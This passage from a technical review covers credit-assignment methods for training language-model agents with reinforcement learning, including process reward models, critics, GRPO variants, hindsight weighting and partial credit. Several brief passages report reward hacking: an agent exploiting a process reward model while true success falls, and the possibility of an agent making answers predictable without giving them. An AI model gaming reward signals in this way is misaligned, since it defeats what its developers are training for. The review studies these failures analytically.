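With $\lambda = 1$, each action's credit is the outcome minus the prediction just before the action, so the predictor only supplies a baseline and its errors can't change the best policy. With $\lambda = 0$, the credit is much less noisy but depends entirely on the predictor. If the true chance of success was 0.8 instead of the predicted 0.2, training would discourage a good second action. A predictor used in this way is called a critic, and most of the methods below depend on its accuracy.

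### Process reward models labelled by further runs

Process reward models became popular in mathematics, where a step of a proof is either correct or not. An agent's actions are harder to classify. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often go back. Their model therefore predicts an action-value, which is how likely the agent is to reach the goal after an action. Choudhury (2025) takes the same approach in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* and also calls the result AgentPRM. His version repeats three stages.

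1. The current policy plays each training task several times. The algorithm labels each action with the average return of the runs that took it in the same state. If ten runs start by going to shelf 1 and six of them succeed, the label is 0.6.
2. A language model learns to predict these labels.
3. The policy learns to choose actions with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that played in stage 1.

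Choudhury trained Llama-3.2-3B on ALFWorld and tested it on games it had not seen.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after imitation learning | 64.9% |
| After one round of AgentPRM | 73.9% |
| After two rounds | 85.8% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% |
| After three rounds, choosing the best of 16 candidates at each turn | 91.0% |

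The model's 23-point gain over its own starting point is more informative than its lead over larger models that had no training on the game. But Choudhury didn't train the same model on the final score alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring steps. It's also unclear how many runs the training took, because the paper gives 10,000 per round in one place and 70,000 in another.

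Stage 3 maximises the predicted score of each action, not a telescoping sum, so errors in the model can change which policy is best. Choudhury observed this with a process reward model trained on 10,000 runs. The success rate in the game reached 82% and then fell to 70% as training continued, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. He tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose together and did not reveal the decline.

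The labels can also come from demonstrations. Choudhury's InversePRM trains a model $Q$ so that

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

is high for an expert's steps and low for the agent's, where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take next. This is inverse reinforcement learning written in terms of action-values. With 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that succeeded 91.0% of the time, the agent reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, while simple imitation of the same demonstrations reached 63.4%. Imitation gives an agent little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, whereas InversePRM trains on states that the agent itself reaches. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an earlier method, StepAgent (2024), that also infers step rewards from expert demonstrations.

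### Labels without extra runs

Process reward models for mathematics often get their labels by returning to each step and sampling several continuations. Xi and colleagues avoid this by using temporal-difference learning, in which the model's own predictions for later steps help label earlier ones. The label for the last step is the actual outcome.

The training loss has two terms. The first penalises errors in the predicted action-values ("promise"), and the second penalises errors in the difference between consecutive predictions ("progress"). A perfect model would have no loss on either term, so adding the second doesn't change what the model should learn. It gives more weight to the differences between steps, which matter most for credit assignment.

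Xi and colleagues tested the model mainly by using it to guide search. At each step, the agent tries up to eight actions from each of eight partial trajectories and keeps the eight resulting trajectories that score best. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on an online shop (WebShop), a grid world with written instructions (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft).

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
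|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on its own successful runs, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Search with a model that predicts only the outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model of step values | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test had about 100 tasks, so the gain on WebShop is large enough to trust, but the 0.7 lead on BabyAI is not. This kind of search requires copying the environment and trying several continuations, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a live customer. Choudhury considers it impractical for agents whose actions have uncertain effects. Xi and colleagues also used the scores to train the 3B model with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, and report steadier learning than with the other reward models.

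Labelling by sampled continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave slightly worse results. Runs in these tasks are short. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the original run, the ratio is roughly half the number of steps, so it would be about 25 for a run of 50 steps.

The comparison of quality is less conclusive because the sampled labels were crude. An action was labeled 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded. An action with a 10% chance of success gets that label 81% of the time, so it looks almost the same as one that nearly always works. Choudhury's labels avoid this problem by averaging the results.

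### Step rewards derived from a policy's probabilities

A developer can also obtain step rewards by comparing the probabilities that two language models give to the same action. iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), collects pairs of trajectories, one successful and one not. It then uses DPO to train a model $\pi_\phi$ that makes the actions in the successful trajectory more probable relative to a reference model. The implicit reward of an action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ has the form

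$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a reward of 0.41, and one whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. iStar trains the agent on a combination of two advantages, one computed from these step rewards and the other from the final outcome. Cui and colleagues derived similar rewards from a success or failure label on each trajectory, which removes the need for pairs.

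Neither approach requires human step labels or a return to earlier states. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends iStar for tasks where other forms of credit assignment require too many resources, although iStar still requires training a second language model.

The data constrain only the sum of the rewards along each trajectory. Suppose successful shopping runs always check both the price and the size, while failed runs check neither. Giving all the credit to the price check fits the data as well as giving it all to the size check, and how training divides the credit depends on how the network generalises. If two runs share an opening, the opening's rewards cancel in the comparison, so that pair provides no information about whether the opening was good.

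### Critics that lose track of early actions

ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024), an earlier method for language-model agents, trains a critic to estimate the value of whole turns and uses those estimates to train the policy that writes the tokens within each turn. The critic can then pass credit back through a few dozen turns instead of thousands of tokens.

A critic can predict returns fairly well overall and still rank individual actions poorly. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, measured this for PPO, whose critic normally predicts the return. They sampled several candidate actions from the same point in a task, ran each one to the end several times, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results. The critic often ranked them correctly near the end of a task, but far from the end its accuracy was close to chance and fluctuated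 during training.

The critic can rank actions in the wrong order when its errors are large relative to the differences between them. If one action leads to success 55% of the time and another 50%, the critic will reverse their order if it underrates the first by 3 points and overrates the second by 3. Collecting more runs doesn't help if the critic keeps making the same errors.

SCALE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability of eventual success. It converts changes in this probability into credit with the GAE formula, replaces the last prediction with the actual outcome, and adds the result to PPO's usual advantage:

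$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{return}} + \beta\, c\, \hat A_t^{\text{success}}.$$

The weight $c$ measures how reliable the success predictions currently are. Suppose half of the runs in a batch succeed. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the trained critic has an error of 0.15 and no overall bias, its error is 40% lower. SCALE computes two measures of this improvement, both 0.4 here, and multiplies them to get $c = 0.16$. A critic that does no better than the constant prediction gets a weight of 0.

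Liu and colleagues report these success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments, and BEACON is a method that guides learning with milestones.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| PPO | 80.4% | 24.0% | 68.7% |
| BEACON, the strongest rival overall | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
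| SCALE | 97.4% | 66.5% | 83.8% |

The ScienceWorld figures overstate how many tasks the agents finished, because a run that reaches the step limit with any points can count as a success. On two tests of tool use with Qwen3-8B, SCALE averaged 50.4, compared with 48.3 for the best competing method and 31.5 for PPO. Its training time per iteration was close to GRPO's.

The step credit accounts for only part of SCALE's gain over PPO. On BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions correctly, PPO scored 36.3 and SCALE 51.8. A version that trained the success prediction but never used it for credit scored 46.3, so about 10 of the 15.5 points did not depend on the step credit, perhaps because the extra prediction task improved the critic. A version without the success output should be close to ordinary PPO but scored 43.3, which suggests that other differences in the set-up also helped.

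In ALFWorld, the only reward is for completing the task, so the undiscounted expected return equals the probability of success. The second output therefore gives the critic no new information there. Any benefit must come from how the critic learns the value, for example from the different loss function.

### An agent that rates its own progress

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Guide, a method that uses the agent itself in place of a separate critic. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress, labels it positive, neutral or negative, and reads it when choosing the action. During part of training, each label also adds +0.1, 0 or −0.1 to the run's reward, and GRPO trains the agent on the total.

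These labels don't form a telescoping sum, so they can change the best policy. If success is worth 1 and each positive label adds 0.1, a quick success with 10 positive labels gets a total reward of 2, but a failed run with 50 gets 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the bonus would bias the agent away from the real goal, so they vary it over 100 training steps. They leave it out for the first 40 steps, raise it to full strength by step 50, and reduce it from step 70 to step 80.

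| Model and task | GRPO | Assessment guides actions only | Assessment also gives reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.6% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

In three of the four rows, most of the improvement came from writing the assessment before acting, which is reasoning rather than a reward. Results also depended on the bonus schedule. On WebShop, the 1.7B model's success rate was 49.2% without the bonus, 39.7% with the bonus at full strength from the start, and 53.2% when the bonus was never removed. Wang and colleagues don't report how much computation the method adds, but the agent has to write extra text at every step, both in training and in use.

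Before any training, the assessments also changed how agents failed on WebShop. Among failed runs, the share in which the agent bought a product without selecting any of the required options fell from 69.1% to 21.6%, while the share in which it kept repeating the same search rose from 17.5% to 67.8%. The agents had apparently learned from their own criticism to avoid hasty purchases, but not how to make good ones.

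### Which findings have been repeated

Two of the warnings have support from more than one group. Liu and colleagues note that their finding about PPO's critics agrees with earlier work by Kazemnejad and colleagues, who found that learned value models often fail to identify the better action. Choudhury's agents learned to exploit a process reward model. Xi and colleagues saw a related problem with other reward models, which stopped helping or made results worse as the agent generated more candidates for them to choose from.

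The gains have less independent support. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compare their method with either version of AgentPRM, and none of these four papers reports that another group has reproduced its main result. Comparing scores between papers doesn't provide that support, because even the same baseline scores differently. With GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues report 77.6% on ALFWorld and 49.1% on ScienceWorld, while Wang and colleagues report 83.6% and 64.0%. These differences of 6 and 15 points are larger than SCALE's lead over the next-best method.

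### Why step rewards go stale

Like any value, a success probability depends on the policy and the environment. In the three-step example, the prediction of 0.2 after the second action may be low only because the agent was bad at the third. Once the agent learns to complete the third action 90% of the time, the correct reward for the second is +0.2 instead of −0.5. Arjona-Medina and colleagues likewise define their ideal step rewards for a specific policy.

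This is why Choudhury keeps each new policy close to the one that produced the labels and trains a new reward model every round. Wang and colleagues tested training without such updates. They trained a 1.7B model to assess progress, with a 32B teacher that had seen how each recorded run ended, and then used the smaller model's assessments to train an agent. The teacher had improved these assessments, but training the agent with them was unstable. Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to a growing difference between the recorded runs and the agent's behavior.

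Changes in tools and users cause the same problem. Suppose a critic predicts that an agent has a 0.4 chance of success in its current state, 0.7 if it queries a database, and 0.2 if it asks the user. The database then goes out of date. Querying it now leads to success 30% of the time, and asking the user leads to success 60% of the time. In both cases, the outcome arrives at the next step. If the developer keeps the old critic, the agent's choice depends on how training uses the critic's predictions.

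| Training signal | Query the database | Ask the user | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old critic's score alone | 0.7 | 0.2 | Query |
| Changes in prediction, new outcomes, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.1 | 0 | Query |
| Changes in prediction, new outcomes, $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.08 | 0.18 | Ask |
| Changes in prediction, new outcomes, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.1 | 0.2 | Ask |

Potential-based shaping does no harm when only the dynamics change, so with $\lambda = 1$ the old predictions cancel and the agent learns the right choice from the new outcomes. A process reward model can still cause harm in this case if its scores directly determine which actions the agent learns.

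The protection weakens in long tasks. For the first of 50 actions, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the actual outcome a weight of only $0.95^{49} \approx 0.08$, and the critic's later predictions make up the rest. Retraining the critic on new runs, as SCALE does after every batch, corrects the predictions but requires new outcomes, which arrive within minutes in a simulator.

None of Choudhury, Xi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, or Wang and colleagues reports an experiment that changes the environment but keeps the old step rewards. Choudhury's unseen games come closest, but they are new tasks under the same rules. A direct test would freeze a process reward model, change how one tool behaves, and then train two agents, one on the frozen model's scores alone and the other on the changes in those scores between steps, together with new outcomes.

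## Step rewards from comparison, replay and hindsight

A critic or process reward model is another network to train, and its scores can go stale. GRPO needs neither. It runs the same task several times and compares the final scores $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four ALFWorld runs try to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and only the first succeeds. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage is $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ for the successful run and $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$ for each failed one.

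GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, so any detour in the first run also gets +1.73. If the agent found and heated the mug in the second run but then put it in the wrong place, GRPO discourages the finding and heating as strongly as the final mistake.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the baseline is also wrong for later steps. The 0.25 is the success rate from the start of the task. Suppose an agent that holds the heated mug succeeds 90% of the time. An action that keeps the chance at 90% then gets an advantage of 1.50 on average, and a mistake that lowers it to 80% still gets 1.27 on average. The difference of 0.23 is small compared with the noise.

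If all four runs fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group, even if some runs came close to succeeding. For an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain only failures. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with both right and wrong answers. This keeps uninformative groups out of the update, but the developer has already used compute to generate the runs.

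Developers can refine this credit without training a separate reward model. They can compare actions taken from the same state, replay the task from an intermediate state, or reassess an earlier action once the outcome is known.

### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for states that runs in a group visited more than once. At each of these anchor states, it compares the discounted returns $G$ that followed the different actions:

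$$A^{\text{anchor}} = \frac{G - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \hat A = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \omega A^{\text{anchor}}.$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns from that state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison. If several runs reach the kitchen and those that open the fridge have higher returns than those that search the drawers, opening the fridge gets extra credit. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes GraphGPO as combining all the runs into one graph of states and crediting an action for progress along the shortest path to the goal.

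GiGPO needs no extra runs. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B has a success rate of 87.5% on ALFWorld with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. The paper also shows how GiGPO's comparison of actions taken from the same state can mislead. In one example, eight runs pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other run takes action B and succeeds.

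Ignoring the discount, the mean return is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action A averages −0.05, while B gets +0.38 from a single run. An action that works only half the time would look this good in half of all single trials. As training progresses, the agent settles on one action in most states and tries others only occasionally, so these uneven comparisons become more common. Their share of anchor states rose from 9% to 28%.

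ECPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, first averages the returns of each action and pulls the average towards the state's mean, as if the agent had taken the action two more times with average results. This lowers B's estimated success rate from 100% to 92%. Dividing by the spread between actions then scales the small remaining gap back up, to +1.34 for B. What protects the agent in this example is a second weight, based on how much of the variation in outcomes the choice of action explains. Here it explains only 2%, which reduces B's credit to +0.03. (The experiments also used a reliability floor of 0.5 for some states, which may let more of this credit through.)

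With the 1.5B model, ECPO raised success from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. Either correction alone gave just under 90% on ALFWorld. The gains with Qwen2.5-7B were smaller (90.8% to 91.9% on ALFWorld and 72.4% to 74.7% on WebShop) and about the size of the variation between training seeds. Collecting more runs also helps. GiGPO with the 1.5B model reached 90.6% on ALFWorld when it used ten runs per group.

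### Search tasks, where states rarely repeat

ALFWorld has a limited set of rooms, objects and commands, so runs often pass through the same state. An agent that writes its own search queries sees a different page of results in almost every run. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) each trained such agents with both GRPO and GiGPO, keeping the base model and the test fixed within a comparison. BrowseComp-Plus questions require evidence from several documents in a fixed collection, and GAIA questions may require web browsing and other tools.

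| Test, base model and study | GRPO | GiGPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B, Tao and colleagues | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Tao and colleagues | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B, Yin and colleagues | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B, Yin and colleagues | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| GAIA, Gemma4-E4B, Yin and colleagues | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 |

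Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the studies used different models, training questions and test questions. GiGPO did worse than GRPO in four of the five rows. The difference is small in three of them, but not on GAIA. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8B agent trained with GiGPO took 6.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 for GRPO, and never opened the documents marked as containing the answer. A plausible explanation is that exact matches between states are rare in search and come from a few unrepresentative points in a run.

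Yin and colleagues' method, Self-Credit, also compares runs but uses a looser match. When the transcript becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The algorithm then checks these citations against the other runs in the group. Two searches match if they return mostly the same documents.

In a successful run, a cited turn gets extra weight unless a failed run cites a matching turn. The extra weight is larger if at least two successful runs cite a match. In a failed run, a cited turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful run cite a match. The algorithm multiplies the run's GRPO advantage by these weights, so a group in which every run fails still provides no training signal, because its advantages are all zero.

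Combining citations with checks scored 40.6 with the 8B model, and neither did as well alone. Giving extra credit to all cited turns in successful runs, without checking them, scored 28.9, and checking randomly selected turns scored 32.5. SUPO, an earlier method that trains with summaries but gives every turn the same credit, scored 32.1. Without the penalty for repeated failures, the 8B agent searched excessively, failed to commit to an answer and scored 26.5. The test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points. Differences of 3 or 4 points between these variants could be chance, but a gap of 8 or more, averaged over three training runs for the main methods, is more convincing.

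### Replaying from an intermediate state

If runs don't happen to pass through the same state, a developer can make them do so. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, returns to an intermediate step of a solution, has the current policy complete it several times, and averages the results. The credit for a step is the change in this average:

$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

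If two of eight continuations succeed from the state before an action and six of eight succeed from the state after it, the action gets a reward of +0.5. This reward is the change in predicted success described in earlier sections, but estimated from sampled outcomes instead of by a trained critic. The estimate has no systematic error because the continuations come from the current policy in the current environment.

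Replay estimates have random error, and reducing it takes many more continuations. When success rates are near 50%, a difference based on eight continuations from each state has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 200 continuations from each state. Even with eight, replaying every step of a 30-step run takes about 3,700 further steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite this extra sampling as a reason to avoid the approach. Tree-GRPO, an agent method from 2025, reduces the sampling by having several runs share their opening steps and branch later.

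Replay is especially easy in mathematics because the state is just the text so far, which anyone can copy. An agent's state also includes files, web pages or other people, so replay for agents usually needs a simulator, as does the guided search described earlier. Researchers have used replay in a simulated wholesale business.

### Looking back from the outcome

Hindsight methods extract more information from runs that have already happened. Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens the fridge 20% of the time and searches the shelves 80% of the time. It goes on to succeed in 60% of the runs that open the fridge and 10% of those that search the shelves. Overall, $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 20\%$ of runs succeed, and 60% of the successful ones opened the fridge. Knowing that a run succeeded therefore makes it three times as likely that the agent opened the fridge. By Bayes' rule, this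 ratio equals the action's effect on success:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3.$$

For the shelves, both sides equal 0.5. Harutyunyan and colleagues built hindsight credit assignment on this relationship in 2019. They trained an extra model to estimate the probability of an action given what happened later.

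HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, uses the agent's own language model instead. After a run, it adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. The model only scores existing text, so this takes about 8.3% of training time. HCAPO converts the scores into weights, multiplies the discounted return by them, compares the result with the group's average, and adds the resulting value to the GRPO advantage. It also removes any negative hindsight credit from successful runs.

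The formula calls for dividing each hindsight probability by the action's original probability, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight score in the run. RELACE, which Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) present in *RELACE*, scores each action both with and without the outcome. The two methods can disagree about which action mattered:

| Action | Probability before | Probability given the outcome | HCAPO's weight | RELACE's weight |
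|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug when it is in view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Open the fridge to look for it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These are the weights for a two-action run before either method limits extreme values. Picking up a mug in plain view is obvious, and the outcome doesn't change its probability, yet HCAPO gives it more credit than the search that found the mug. RELACE gives more credit to the search. It then applies its weights to the returns and, like GiGPO, compares actions from the same state.

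In an ablation on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO succeeded 73.8% of the time. Weighting the returns by the hindsight score alone raised this to 75.8%, and the full method reached 79.4%. Weighting an action's return but comparing it with unweighted returns, a seemingly minor inconsistency, lowered success to 60.9%.

Neither method can locate the mistake in a failed run, because both multiply the weight by the run's return, which is zero after a failure. Hindsight therefore only redistributes credit within successful runs. The probabilities are also the model's estimates rather than observed frequencies. If the model assigns a high probability to mugs being on shelves, adding a successful outcome to the prompt may not change its estimate for the fridge. Chakrabarti and Indurthi accordingly describe their weights as a measure of relevance, not of causal contribution.

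As with the trained critics, differences in the baselines make it hard to judge how much hindsight adds. These are the reported success rates on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Study and new method | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ECPO | 52.6% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Tan and colleagues, HCAPO | 56.8% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi, RELACE | 71.4% | 73.8% | 79.4% |

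Results in the GRPO column differ by 19 points, even though the benchmark, base model and algorithm are the same. GiGPO's advantage over GRPO ranges from 2.5 to 12 points. Tan and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers, as did Chakrabarti and Indurthi, who report that RELACE beats HCAPO by 10.9 points. But in their table, plain GRPO also beats HCAPO, so much of that lead probably comes from differences in the set-up. With the 7B model, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld and GiGPO 90.8%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. An optional smoothing step, which shares credit between neighbouring actions, raised HCAPO's result to 96.9%. I think state comparison and hindsight both improve on GRPO in these two environments, but neither is clearly better than the other.

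### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE uses information that the agent didn't have, as hindsight methods do, but it assigns credit by changes in a prediction, as RUDDER does. The prediction comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, TRACE gives this copy the transcript so far and computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the words in the correct answer. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the credit for the next turn is

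$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap gives a turn a credit of 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. Suppose the gap is 4.1 at the start, 4.0 after a search that lists a useful link, and 1.0 after the agent opens the link. The search gets 0.02 and opening the link gets 1.39. This undervalues the search, because the agent couldn't have opened the link without it. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns. If the turn after the agent opens the link gets no credit, the search now gets 0.46.

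These credits can be positive even when every run in a group gives a wrong answer, so the agent can learn from groups that GRPO can't use. The one-step credits form a telescoping sum, so a useless detour adds no net credit, though averaging over later turns makes the cancellation inexact. But a failed run keeps the credit it gets for ending with a small gap, so an agent could in principle gain credit by making the answer predictable without giving it, for example by listing many candidates. TRACE limits this risk by weighting turn credit at 0.2 and the outcome at 1.

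Tao and colleagues trained search agents on synthetic questions with up to 60 tool calls per run. On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE beat GRPO by 5.6 points with the 4B model and 6.2 with the 30B model. In an ablation, the 4B model scored 35.5 with the log-ratio reward, 32.4 when rewarded for the change in log-probability instead, and 30.0 with GRPO. Giving turn credit the highest weight they tried removed most of the gain, lowering the score to 31.1. Looking too many turns ahead gave 28.9, slightly worse than no turn credit. Each ablation is a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but the drops of 4 to 7 points suggest that the amount of credit needs careful tuning.

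### Partial credit from a reference solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, compare runs with a worked solution instead of with each other. They break one reference solution per task into intermediate results, or points, and reward the agent whenever it reaches a new one. If $\phi(s)$ counts the points reached so far, the reward for a step is

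$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

Simply counting points is biased against proofs that skip some of them. Suppose the reference proof of a theorem has five points, the last of which is the theorem itself. An agent that finds a shorter proof may pass through only one intermediate point before reaching the theorem, and so score 2. An agent that follows the reference but gets stuck just before the end scores 4, so training would favour the failed proof over the complete one.

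Progressive point matching fixes this by recording which points are prerequisites for others. When the agent reaches a point, it also gets credit for every point that leads to it in the reference. An agent that reaches the theorem by any route gets all 5, and no other agent can. Fu, Frans and colleagues prove that this reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy reaches the answer with certainty.

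That condition is important. Suppose the best available strategy proves the theorem half the time and otherwise reaches no points, while a cautious one always reaches four points and never finishes. The first averages 2.5 points and the second 4, so partial credit favors the strategy that never succeeds. Potential shaping would avoid this by subtracting the points at the end of a failed run. Progressive point matching doesn't subtract them, because then all the failed runs in a group would still have the same total score.

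The claimed efficiency gain grows exponentially with the number of points $n$. The theorem assumes that the agent reaches each point independently with probability $p$ once the prerequisites are in place. It measures the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update relative to its random variation. With a reward only for the final answer, this ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$, so the number of runs needed grows as $1/p^n$. If $p = 0.5$, $1/p^n$ is about a thousand for 10 points and a million for 20.

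With credit for each turn, the ratio instead scales with the average number of points reached divided by its standard deviation. For independent subproblems with $p = 0.5$, this quantity rises from 3.2 for 10 points to 4.5 for 20. If each point depends on the one before, the quantity stays near 0.7 however long the chain is. The gain is large only when the agent often fails at individual points. At $p = 0.99$, an agent solves 82% of 20-point tasks, so the final answer is already informative.

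Results on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic mathematics problems, follow the same pattern. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's success rates after equal amounts of training. Task length is the length of the shortest path from the given facts to the answer. Verifree is a competing method that rewards reasoning that makes the known solution more probable.

| Training signal | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
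|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Verifree | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Points, one total for the whole run | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Giving credit for each segment worked slightly worse than giving no partial credit on the shortest problems, but much better on the longer ones. The benefit was smaller on real mathematics. After training on ordinary competition problems, progressive point matching solved 45.9% of held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for GRPO and 46.1% for Verifree. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, it scored 53.5%, below GRPO's 56.0%. It did best on problems so hard that the starting model had failed all 16 attempts, where it also beat POPE, a method that starts the agent partway through a known solution.

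The method needs a reference solution for every training task, so developers can't use it unless they have worked solutions or a stronger model that can write them. Outside simple puzzles, it also needs a judge to recognise when an agent has reached a given point in the solution. Fu, Frans and colleagues used Gemini models for both the solutions and the judge. To choose the judge's instructions, they gave the agent longer and longer parts of the reference solution and checked that the judge's score rose along with the agent's success rate. This is also a form of replay, but it is used once to calibrate the judge rather than at every training step.

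### Checkable endings and unchanged environments

In nearly all of these tests, a program or a judge with an answer key can check the outcome within minutes, such as whether the mug is in the cabinet, the product matches the request, or the answer is correct. TRACE and progressive point matching depend on this even more than GRPO does, because they need the correct answer or a full solution during training. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to short answers with a known ground truth. A negotiation or a business plan may have no single answer whose probability a model could track.

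The environments also stayed the same throughout training. If one changed, credit computed from new runs should adapt better than an old process reward model, as in the earlier example of the database that goes out of date. But an agent would still earn a point for querying that database if the query were in the reference solution, and TRACE's answer key would become wrong if the facts changed. None of the experiments tests this, though TRACE comes closest by training on an offline document collection and testing on live web search, where the 4B agent scored 44.6 on GAIA and the GRPO agent 38.8. That is evidence that the trained policy transfers, but it doesn't show how the turn rewards would handle a change, because they were no longer in use during testing.

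Group methods also need several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Eight attempts at finding a mug take minutes, but a company can't sell to the same customer eight times under identical conditions and wait six weeks for each result.

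## Real outcomes that arrive days or months later

A model can forecast the same election eight times from the same information, and the one result scores all eight forecasts. A sales pitch can't be repeated on the same customer in this way. Forecasting is therefore convenient for studying how to train on slow outcomes. A developer can wait for the outcome or predict it from early signals. Researchers have tried both approaches with real events and real users, whereas raters in the shopping studies saw simulated consequences.

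### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model gives an event the probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common rewards are the negative Brier score and the log score:

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = -(p-y)^2, \qquad R_{\text{log}} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

If the true probability is $q$ and the model forecasts $p$, the expected Brier reward is $-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$, which is highest when $p = q$. The log score has the same property, so under either reward a model does best by reporting the probability it believes. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would treat forecasts of 51% and 99% alike. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise overconfidence.

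The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the log score. For a forecast of 99.9%, the penalties are 1.00 and 6.91.

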